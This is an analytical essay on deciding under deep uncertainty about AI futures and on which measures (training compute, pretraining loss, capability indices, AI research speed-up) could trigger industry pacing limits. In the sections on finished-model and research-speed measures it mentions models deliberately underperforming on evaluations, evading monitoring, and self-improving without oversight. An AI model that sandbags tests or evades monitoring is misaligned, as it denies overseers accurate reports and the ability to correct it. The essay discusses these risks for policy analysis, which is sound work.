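Which of these applies to future uses of AI depends on how far ahead one looks. Next month's share of coding requests is close to a case of risk, because companies can count this month's. Over several years the uncertainty is deep, since experts disagree about how fast abilities will grow and how bad the mistakes would be. Further ahead, unawareness matters more, because designers can't list uses that nobody has imagined. They can also leave out familiar kinds of work. SuperGLUE's eight tasks, chosen in 2019, include no programming, but coding now has a quarter of the weight in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

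### Three options and three advisers

In this invented example, a government can let an AI developer proceed, require tests first, or order a pause. The result of each choice depends on how much AI capability grows. The payoffs measure net benefit to society on an interval scale.

| Option | Small growth | Moderate growth | Large growth | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 | 4 | −20 | 23 |
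| Test first | 7 | 5 | −2 | 5 |
| Pause | 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

Three advisers accept these payoffs but disagree about the probabilities. The next table gives each option's expected payoff by each adviser's estimate.

| Adviser | Probability of small, moderate and large growth | Proceed | Test first | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 8.2 | 6.45 | 0.25 |
| Erik | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
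| Faye | 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | −11.6 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

Dina would proceed, Erik would test and Faye would pause.

### Acting on a best guess

The standard advice is to settle on one set of probabilities, however rough, and choose the option with the highest expected payoff. If the government averages the three advisers' probabilities, the expected payoff is 3.9 for testing, 1.2 for pausing and −0.2 for proceeding. Weighting the advisers equally is no more neutral than weighting the tasks equally, but here the result is fairly stable. Proceeding would come out ahead only if Dina's view had more than about 80% of the weight, with the rest split equally between Erik and Faye.

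This approach always gives an answer, and anyone can check how much the guess would have to change to alter that answer. Critics object that the evidence may not support any particular number. If the government had heard only from Dina, it would have used the method with the same confidence.

### Keeping a set of priors

Another approach is to keep every prior that the evidence allows. Under a rule called maximality, an option is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected payoff under every prior in the set. In the example, the priors differ so widely that each of the three options has the highest expected payoff under at least one prior, so all three are permissible.

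A narrower set of probabilities can be enough to decide, even without an exact forecast. Suppose the advisers agree only that the chance of large growth is between 15% and 37%. Testing then has the highest expected payoff however they divide the remaining probability between small and moderate growth, so it is the only permissible option.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, E-admissibility, which permits an option only if it is best under at least one prior in the set. Suppose the only test available is so slow and unreliable that testing first would yield 1, 2 and −2. None of the advisers would choose to test first, so E-admissibility rules it out. Maximality still permits it, because Faye thinks it better than proceeding and Dina thinks it better than pausing.

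Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, finds faults in both rules. E-admissibility forbids a common response to Ellsberg's urn. Many people prefer a $100 bet on red to one on black, but also prefer a $100 bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". No single prior supports both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the reverse. Maximality allows both, which counts in its favour if it is reasonable to avoid bets with unknown odds.

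But maximality can let people miss a certain gain. Suppose one bet pays $15 if an event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't, and a second bet loses $10 if the event happens and pays $15 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees $5. Yet maximality allows someone with a wide enough range of probabilities for the event to turn down each bet in turn.

A more cautious rule, Γ-maximin, is to choose the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest. With the three advisers' priors and the original test, that option is testing, whose lowest expected payoff is 0.5, compared with 0.25 for pausing. If a fourth adviser put the chances at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, testing's lowest expected payoff would fall to −0.4, and pausing would become the better option under this rule. Mogensen objects that rationality may permit this much pessimism but surely does not require it.

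### Minimising the largest regret

Minimax regret does not require probabilities. Regret is the gap between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same future. If growth is large, the best option is pausing, which yields 3, while proceeding yields −20, so proceeding has a regret of 23. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is testing, whose largest regret is 5.

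Ignoring probabilities is also the rule's weakness. The government would still test even if it thought the chance of large growth was one in a million, although proceeding would then be better unless moderate growth was very likely. The choice can also depend on an option that nobody takes, much as adding a weak AI system can change the order of the leaders on a win-rate leaderboard. Suppose someone adds a permanent ban with payoffs of −10, −10 and 15. The ban's largest regret is 20, so the government wouldn't choose it. But it raises the best payoff under large growth from 3 to 15, which raises testing's largest regret to 17 and pausing's only to 12, so the government would now pause.

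### Robust decision making

Robust decision making means looking for a plan that works acceptably in many futures instead of one that works best in the most likely future. Lempert and Popper, analysts at the US research organisation RAND, trace it to the early 1990s, when they were working on climate change and on eastern Europe's transition from communism. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) replaces the question of what the future will bring with the question of which actions today fit our long-term interests.

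Analysts start with a computer model that turns assumptions into results. Lempert describes running it thousands to millions of times with different assumptions to see where a proposed policy fails. Analysts then use algorithms to look for what the failures have in common, a step called scenario discovery. They have used it to find the weak points of a regional transport plan for Sacramento, California. They can then revise the plan and test it again. Lempert (2015) recommends adaptive strategies, which change as new information arrives, and says the computer should help people deliberate and not dictate their conclusions.

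In the example, testing leads to a small loss, and only if growth is large. Analysts might therefore add a rule to halt the project if the tests show certain warning signs. Suppose this rule lowers the payoffs when growth is smaller but prevents the loss when growth is large, so that the plan's payoffs become 6, 4 and 1. The revised plan never makes a loss, and its largest regret is 4.

Analysts using this method still have to define "acceptable". If it means never falling more than 5 below the best option, the original version of testing qualifies. If it means never ending below zero, that version fails and pausing qualifies. Analysts also have to choose which futures to simulate, and they can't include one nobody has thought of. An adaptive plan offers some protection against such a future if that future triggers the plan's warning signs.

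### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers have asked whether anyone can know enough about an action's consequences to base a choice on them. James Lenman argued in 2000 that we know almost nothing about those consequences, because they continue for as long as history does. *Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. The delay from helping her changes when other people arrive at places, which may change which children some of them conceive, and therefore everything those children do.

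The unforeseeable effects of an action probably don't cancel out. If they are independent and equally likely to be good or bad, the size of their total tends to grow with the square root of their number. But for any story in which helping the lady leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. Greaves concludes that the unforeseeable effects contribute nothing to the difference in expected value, so we can decide based on the foreseeable benefit. She calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

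Complex cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons to expect each of two actions to have the better long-run effects, and no clear way to weigh those reasons. Insecticide-treated bednets save children from malaria, but saving them also affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Nothing justifies assuming that these arguments cancel out. Greaves says that decisions about going to war or raising taxes have the same structure, as do many everyday choices. Most people make those everyday choices without feeling paralysed, which she takes as a sign that cluelessness may be less deep than it seems. Yim argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

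Mogensen combines complex cluelessness with maximality, which requires preferring one option to another only if every reasonable prior favours it. An evaluator estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could achieve as much good as saving a young child's life for between $757 and $3,197, while the Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on granting a sick child's wish. But if long-run effects dominate, a tiny change in the risk of human extinction could outweigh the lives saved, and nobody knows which way either donation changes that risk. Some reasonable prior will then favour Make-A-Wish, so maximality does not require an impartial donor to prefer the bednets. Mogensen admits he can't prove that the priors must be so spread out. He is inclined to think the usual ranking, which puts bednets first, is right, but knows of no convincing decision theory that supports it without understating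 the uncertainty.

### Unawareness

DiGiovanni, in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), argues that the problem is harder because we haven't thought of many possibilities and understand others only in outline. For example, "AI takes over" covers futures in which people keep nothing and futures in which they keep a share of the universe's resources. He proposes calculating an action's expected value under every plausible way of filling in such outlines, plus a catch-all for the possibilities we haven't thought of. Under his proposal, one action is better than another only if its expected value is higher in all of these calculations.

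The catch-all is hard to estimate partly because the possibilities people think of are a biased sample. People who like to act may notice more reasons for acting, and what they read and who their friends are affect which reasons they hear. Someone who discovers an unexpected drawback to a plan should probably suspect there are others, but it is unclear how many.

One of DiGiovanni's examples is work on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they have harmful goals. He supposes that this work could lower the chance of a takeover by 2 percentage points or raise it by 1, perhaps by making companies complacent. He says he made up these figures, since his point is that nothing justifies more precise ones. With estimates this imprecise, control work is beneficial under some assumptions and harmful under others.

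DiGiovanni's own *Cluelessness* (2026), a summary of his case, divides it into three premises:

- To prefer an action for its total consequences, we need grounds to expect that an idealised version of ourselves would give it a higher expected value.
- If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such grounds.
- Our understanding of the consequences for the whole universe is that coarse.

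He does not conclude that nothing matters. Rules such as honesty and virtues such as compassion can still guide action.

### Replies

One reply is that the effects we are unaware of should cancel out in expectation, because we don't know whether they are good or bad. DiGiovanni answers that this ignorance doesn't give us reason to think the good and bad effects are equally strong. Another reply is that there is some imprecision, but it isn't severe. Greaves and William MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, doubt that any reasonable set of priors includes one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks this understates the ways such efforts could backfire. The dispute is partly about how to extrapolate from past discoveries of unexpected harm, and neither side can settle it decisively.

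*A case for ignoring unawareness* argues on practical grounds that we should assume DiGiovanni's argument is wrong, because if it is right, we have no good reason to choose any action over another. This overlooks the other moral reasons that DiGiovanni leaves in place. If those reasons and a doubtful forecast favor different actions, someone who ignores the argument may act differently from someone who accepts it.

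Elliott Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026) challenges the argument even for someone who keeps a very wide set of priors. It starts from options that aren't best under any prior, like the poor test, with payoffs of 1, 2 and −2. A lottery with a 20% chance of proceeding and an 80% chance of pausing has expected payoffs of 2, 2.4 and −1.6, which are higher in every future and so give a reason to reject the poor test. Thornley recommends choosing an option that is uniquely best under some prior, rather than the lottery itself.

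This eliminates some options but gives weak support to the rest. For example, proceeding is the single best option by Dina's estimate but disastrous by Faye's. In the discussion of Thornley's essay, Jesse Clifton, who helped judge a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, also pointed out that nobody would still prefer the lottery after it had picked an option. Thornley conceded there that his practical test for finding options that are never best doesn't work.

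Magnus Vinding objects that maximality is too sensitive to outliers. If an option is better under a thousand priors but worse under one, the preference for it disappears. Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026) suggests grading how much better one option is, for example by comparing the midpoints of their ranges of expected value. In the three-adviser example, the midpoints are 3.5 for testing, 1.3 for pausing and −1.7 for proceeding, so the government would have a reason to test. In the comments, Clifton replies that adding the same background effects to both options can reverse a midpoint ranking. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can locate the ends of the ranges well enough to find the midpoints.

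Another proposal, bracketing, is to decide based only on the consequences one is not clueless about. DiGiovanni finds it promising in principle but doubts that its best-motivated versions can guide decisions.

Thornley's essay won the competition, and Vinding's, which defends bracketing, shared second place. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the competition drew 76 essays and that the judges withheld an extra prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds. The judges were Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni himself, so their verdict is informed but hardly neutral.

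### From actions to metrics

Greaves, Mogensen and DiGiovanni discuss choices between actions, and they do not apply their arguments to metrics or the weights in a benchmark. The arguments fit some claims about metrics better than others. DiGiovanni accepts intuitive comparisons when people understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar cases. A hospital choosing transcription software can meet both conditions, but nobody meets them for a measure meant to capture AI's total effect on the future.

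Comparing two AI systems resembles simple cluelessness when they differ only slightly. There may be no particular reason to think that unforeseen tasks will favour either, so an evaluator can reasonably judge them on the known tasks alone. The comparison is more like complex cluelessness when a new system is much better at research that could cure diseases and also at research that could create weapons.

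An evaluator can at least calculate how much worse a system would have to do on missing tasks to lose its lead. In the first section's example, the new system leads the old one by 4 points with equal weights on three tasks. If missing tasks deserve 10% of the total weight, the new system stays ahead unless it is more than 36 points worse on them. That threshold falls to 9.3 points if they deserve 30%, and to 4 points if they deserve half. Nobody knows the right share, but AI abilities are strongly correlated, so a 36-point deficit is unlikely for a system with a clear lead on a wide range of tests, though a 4-point deficit would not be surprising.

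### When the choice of metric changes the decision

A metric can affect a decision by changing the forecast. Suppose everyone in the three-option example puts the chance of moderate growth at 10%. The government should then proceed if the chance of large growth is below about 12%, pause if it is above 55%, and test first if it is in between.

An argument about which metric is right matters to the decision only if the metrics lead to forecasts on different sides of a threshold. If an analyst who follows pretraining loss puts the chance of large growth at 20% and one who follows the Epoch Capabilities Index puts it at 50%, both recommend testing despite their large disagreement. If their estimates are 10% and 15%, they disagree much less, but the first recommends proceeding and the second recommends testing.

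The choice of metric also affects the payoffs, because it reflects a view of which gains and harms count. Testing has an expected payoff 2 points higher than proceeding under Erik's probabilities. If he valued the harm from proceeding under large growth at −10 instead of −20, the two options would tie at 4.8.

### What another measurement is worth

A measurement helps a decision only if some possible result would change the decision. If the advisers could learn for certain how much capability would grow, each would pick the best option for that amount of growth. By Dina's probabilities, this would yield 9.4 on average, compared with 8.2 without the information, so the information is worth up to 1.2 to her. The same calculation gives 2.8 for Erik and 2.3 for Faye.

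Real tests are less reliable. Suppose a study gives a warning 80% of the time if growth will be large and 10% if it won't. Erik would put the chance of a warning at 24%. A warning would raise his estimate of the chance of large growth from 20% to 67%, and he would pause. Without one, his estimate would fall to about 5%, and he would proceed. The study raises his expected payoff from 4.8 to 5.84, so it is worth 1.04 to him.

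| Adviser | Choice without the study | Choice after a warning | Choice after no warning | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | Proceed | Test first | Proceed | 0.46 |
| Erik | Test first | Pause | Proceed | 1.04 |
| Faye | Pause | Pause | Test first | 0.83 |

All three advisers should support the study if it costs less than about 0.45, including any cost of delay. They still won't agree on the probabilities or on what to do after seeing the result, but they will disagree less about what to do. If the study gives a warning, all three prefer testing to proceeding, so maximality rules out proceeding. Without a warning, all three prefer testing to pausing, so it rules out pausing.

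A weaker study might be worthless to some of them. If it gave a warning 30% of the time before large growth and 20% of the time otherwise, Dina would proceed whatever it found. A very precise benchmark can be worthless for the same reason if it measures an ability that is irrelevant to the choice.

People who keep a set of priors can sometimes have reason to refuse free evidence, because a result may widen their range of probabilities. Mogensen cites a finding by Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele that Γ-maximin may require someone to pay to avoid free information, while maximality sometimes permits but never requires this.

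These calculations also assume that the list of futures is complete. If a study reveals a possibility that nobody had listed, the figures understate its value. A study may also have side effects. For example, if the government publishes a new benchmark to learn how fast a dangerous ability is growing, developers may train their models on similar tasks, which may make the ability grow faster.

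## Which measure should trigger limits on AI development?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down together, an idea known as pacing. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out that the call did not specify how to measure the pace. An agreement would need a trigger, a value of some measure at which a developer has to stop, slow down or pass a safety check. The main candidates for that measure are the computing power used for training, pretraining loss, an index of capability, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

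A good trigger has to take effect before a dangerous model is in use and keep working even when developers would gain by staying just under its threshold.

### Training compute

A developer has to plan how many operations a training run will take, so a regulator can apply a compute threshold before the run starts. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

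In December 2026 Kaplan revealed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A limit at 10²⁶ would have allowed all of these models. He added that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high, so a regulator relying on those estimates could have wrongly concluded that some of the models exceeded the limit.

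Any fixed compute threshold also weakens with time. Ho and colleagues estimated that each year developers need about a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train this year would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after. A developer can stay under the threshold by improving its algorithms and data, or by having models reason for longer when they answer. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is a reason to limit the total compute a company uses for research, and not only the size of one training run.

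### Pachocki's common limits

On 22 November Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on log-perplexity (pretraining loss) and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until researchers reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, after which the next limit would apply. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

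The case for using loss is based on OpenAI's history. According to KIberblick, Pachocki says fluent conversation arrived at a loss of about 0.99 (GPT-3.5), usable written reasoning at about 0.91 (GPT-4), and large advances in computer security and mathematics below 0.8. After OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single chat thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027.

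Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's forecast of further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. "I don't know what those capabilities will be," Pachocki writes, adding that developers may not be testing for them today. GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761. At the rate METR measured for OpenAI since February, a new model would reach 0.70 about five months after Astra and 0.68 about six months after it. At OpenAI's average rate since GPT-4o, reaching those levels would take 13 to 17 months.

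Pachocki's admission can support either side. If nobody can list which abilities are coming, tests for specific abilities may miss them, while a general measure gives at least some warning. But it is hard to justify setting the limit at 0.70 rather than 0.73 or 0.65. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki also concedes that nobody knows how low loss can go, and that near that minimum a small improvement could correspond to a large jump in ability.

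Loss still has a clear advantage over compute. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, Tenobrus, who says in a personal capacity that loss is "directionally much better than just compute", because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. If a better algorithm lets a developer reach a loss of 0.70 with a sixth of the operations, a loss limit will reflect the gain, unlike a compute threshold. Loss is also available early. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that developers can measure perplexity during training, before ordinary benchmarks are usable, so they could stop a run before it crosses the limit.

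### Are the laboratories' figures comparable?

Davidmanheim objected that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This lowers their loss per token, so applying the same limit to both companies without adjusting for tokens would make Anthropic look closer to the limit than it is. Three OpenAI employees replied that the company wasn't yet making a specific proposal and that the adjustment is not hard.

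*The weighted perplexity benchmark* describes one way to adjust for differences in how models split text into tokens. An evaluator multiplies a model's average loss by its number of tokens to get its total loss on a text, then divides by the other model's number of tokens. Suppose model A splits a text into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.72, and model B splits it into 1,300 with an average of 0.60. If limits apply once loss falls below 0.70, B appears to have crossed the threshold and A has not. But B's total loss is 780 and A's is 720, so B's adjusted loss is 0.78 and A predicts the text better.

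The OpenAI employees are right that the arithmetic is easy. Getting both models to predict the same text is harder, because each company currently tests on its own private code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that outsiders can therefore compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their levels. Mowshowitz thinks this is fine at first, because the trend within each company's models matters most. Slopes would be enough for tracking progress, but a common limit requires comparing levels.

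### Kaplan's three drawbacks

凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out Kaplan's three reasons against using loss as a limit, though Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool. The first is that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. For example, a limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

The second drawback is that developers could easily make their loss look worse by changing how they train a model, without making it less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Suppose one token in a hundred contains a Z, and the model's loss on each of those rises by 15 because it gives them almost no probability. Its average loss would rise by 0.15, so a model with a loss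 of 0.76 would score 0.91, about the same as GPT-4.

Davidmanheim accepts that a developer could easily sabotage its model's loss on a known dataset, but thinks most other plausible metrics are easier to game. An auditor could also look for suspicious patterns, such as a high loss on one letter. Smaller distortions would be harder to find because loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the more accurate of two models can have the higher loss. Suppose two models answer ten questions with two options each. A model that gives every right answer a probability of 60% gets them all right and has a loss of 0.51. A model that gives nine right answers 99% and the tenth 40% gets one wrong but has a loss of only 0.10.

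The third drawback Kaplan gives is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica reports a worry that laboratories could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train. The first model after the limit was lifted might then be a much larger step than the one the limit prevented.

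These are strong objections to a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki's proposal also mentions other measurements. Larsen and colleagues conclude that even a simple loss limit would be good, though not as good as other pacing proposals, and that it could be part of a larger set of rules.

### Measuring the finished model

Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) reports that he sees these measures as compatible with Amodei's proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

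A capability index reflects gains from reinforcement learning, but evaluators can calculate it only once a model is nearly finished. A limit triggered that late can prevent the model's use, but it can't stop someone from stealing the model. An overall score may also barely change when a model gains one dangerous skill. Companies' safety frameworks therefore set separate thresholds for particular abilities, such as helping a person with basic training make a biological weapon.

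A developer could stay under an index limit by testing its model at a low effort setting, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score on the Artificial Analysis index by 23 points. The model might also deliberately underperform, which is one reason to measure its ability to evade monitoring. Outsiders would struggle to check the result if each company used its own index. Anthropic, for example, adapted Epoch AI's index using about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

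### Measuring the speed-up of AI research

Kaplan's main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors without human oversight. The most direct measure of this is how much AI speeds up AI research, and an increase is an early sign of faster progress. This measure could still miss a model that helps people make weapons but is of little use to AI researchers.

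The pace of progress is also the hardest of the four to measure. METR's estimates for Anthropic fall on both sides of the company's threshold of a doubled pace, depending on the analysis. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. The estimate is also based on past progress, which delays the trigger. If it takes a year to confirm that the pace has doubled, the company will by then have made advances that would have taken two years at the old pace.

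Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers figures that are easier to publish: how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. The share of research that AI performs doesn't determine how much faster research gets. If AI takes over tasks that used to fill 10% of researchers' time, research becomes at most 1.11 times as fast, however many tasks those are, whereas taking over tasks that filled 80% could make it up to five times as fast. A developer could stay under a limit on either AI's share of research or the speed-up by crediting people with work that AI mostly did. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk staff, which would make such misreporting harder to hide.

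### Who pays for a mistake?

A false alarm delays a model that would have been safe. Customers wait for better software, and patients may wait for treatments the model would have helped find. The developer loses revenue, and perhaps its lead if rivals have not accepted the same limit. A miss lets a dangerous model through, and most of the people it harms may have had no say in the limit or share in the profits.

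The rule for deciding whether to adopt a new system also applies here. Stopping a model has the lower expected loss when the chance that it is dangerous exceeds the loss from a false alarm (stopping a safe model) divided by the combined losses from a false alarm and a miss (allowing a dangerous one). Suppose society loses 10 units from a false alarm and 490 from a miss. The limit should then apply once the chance of danger passes 2%. If the developer bears 6 units of the first loss and only 24 of the second, it would minimise its own expected loss by stopping only above 20%. A company that set its own trigger this way would accept ten times as much risk as society should.

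Officials may lean the other way, because people will blame them for a disaster they allowed but seldom notice a treatment that came late. A missed danger could also hurt developers beyond the direct harm it causes. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that alarmed politicians without a prepared method would use a blunt one, such as shutting down a laboratory or banning new models.

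### A definition that prefers false positives

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict how much compute companies use to improve AI capabilities, which requires a rule for deciding which work counts. They say it is much more acceptable for the rule to include work that doesn't accelerate AI progress than to leave out work that does.

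One reason to agree is that companies can exploit what the definition leaves out, but not what it wrongly includes. Suppose it leaves out a type of research that speeds up progress and uses 3% of a company's compute. The company can shift more work into that type of research until it uses 30%. If the definition instead wrongly counts a safety project that uses 3%, the error gives the company no reason to expand the project.

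Safety research that was wrongly counted would still have to compete with profitable work for a limited budget. Westover and Sheffield note that counting everything an AI company does would be simplest. They exclude some activities so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information. They also treat work that needs little compute as negligible. This keeps the rule manageable, but an idea for a better algorithm could matter more than a large experiment, even if it needs little compute.

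Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of compute that companies spend on capabilities research. Companies would publish their compute use, and independent auditors would check it. Their example company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a burst of AI-driven AI progress, by a year, but say they are not very confident in any of the details. Unlike a threshold for a single training run, the cap would cover the experiments that make later runs more efficient.

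If the trigger is the share of compute a developer uses for research, the developer could evade it by using outside compute or mislabelling research. In the longer web version, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that basic auditing would not be enough to prevent this, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% for research could be using 21%.

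### One trigger or several?

Combining measures changes which models a rule wrongly stops or wrongly allows. With a loss limit of 0.88 and a limit of 140 on Anthropic's capability index, GPT-4.5 crosses only the first and o3 only the second. A rule triggered by either limit would have stopped both models, while a rule that requires crossing both limits would have stopped neither.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous. Each of three measures flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones, and the measures' errors are independent.

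| Rule for stopping a model | Dangerous models missed | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One measure flags it | 10 | 95 |
| Any of three flags it | 0.4 | 257 |
| At least two of three flag it | 5.2 | 27 |
| All three flag it | 24.4 | 1 |

Requiring two of the three measures to flag a model produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than relying on one measure. This rule does the least total harm when a miss is between about 1.3 and 48 times as harmful as a false alarm. Above that range, it is better to stop a model when any measure flags it, and below it, only when all three do. The rules would differ less with real measures, because their errors overlap. If all three measures made exactly the same mistakes, the four rules would give the same results.

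Requiring every measure to agree would also let developers avoid restrictions by keeping just one measure below its threshold. Kaplan thinks they could manipulate loss with almost no effort, so a rule that required loss and two other measures to cross their thresholds might restrict hardly anyone. If crossing any one threshold is enough, a developer has to stay under all three, but one badly chosen threshold can delay many safe models.

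The response to a flag matters as much as the rule. In the example, stopping a model on any flag affects about 307 of the 1,000 models. Making each of them wait a year would be a very heavy burden, but requiring only two weeks of tests would be a much lighter one. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar approach, in which evaluators first compare a new model with older ones that developers have judged safe. If the comparison is inconclusive, they test for skills that would remove an obstacle to serious harm and then, if necessary, simulate much of an attack.

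Compute and loss are better suited to the first stage because they are available early and fairly easy to measure. Tests of the finished model are a better basis for deciding whether to stop it. The first stage has to be sensitive, since a model it doesn't flag may never get the more careful tests. It also has to use more than loss, which could miss a model like o3 whose gains came from reinforcement learning.

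Stopping a model is also easier than knowing when to resume. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue. He prefers limits on compute and delays in deployment. Pachocki's milestone is meant to address this problem, but developers would have to agree in advance on what a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring must be able to do.

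### The companies' interests

The companies proposing these measures would be subject to them, and they differ in what they stand to lose. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's loss shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, which is some evidence that the proposal is serious. But without an adjustment for tokens, a common limit would restrict Anthropic sooner than it should.

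Anthropic objects to a measure on which its models could look closest to the limit, and prefers others that depend heavily on its internal benchmarks and on evidence it can redact. But Kaplan's argument is not purely self-serving, because a capability limit could also restrict Anthropic early, since its models are among the leaders. His disclosure about training compute also weakens the case for a threshold that would not have restricted most of those models.

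Companies that are behind can gain from any limit that holds back the leader. Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested moving some of Meta's compute from research to serving customers, and that a cynic might say this suits a company that is better at releasing products than at making breakthroughs. Critics outside the companies also have preferences. Larsen and Westover rate a loss limit below other proposals, and each helped write proposals to limit research compute.

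The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that the company will find it difficult to get developers to agree. An independent body could remove some of the obstacles by keeping a secret text for measuring the loss of every company's models and running the capability tests itself. It would also need the right to publish any result that decides whether a limit applies.
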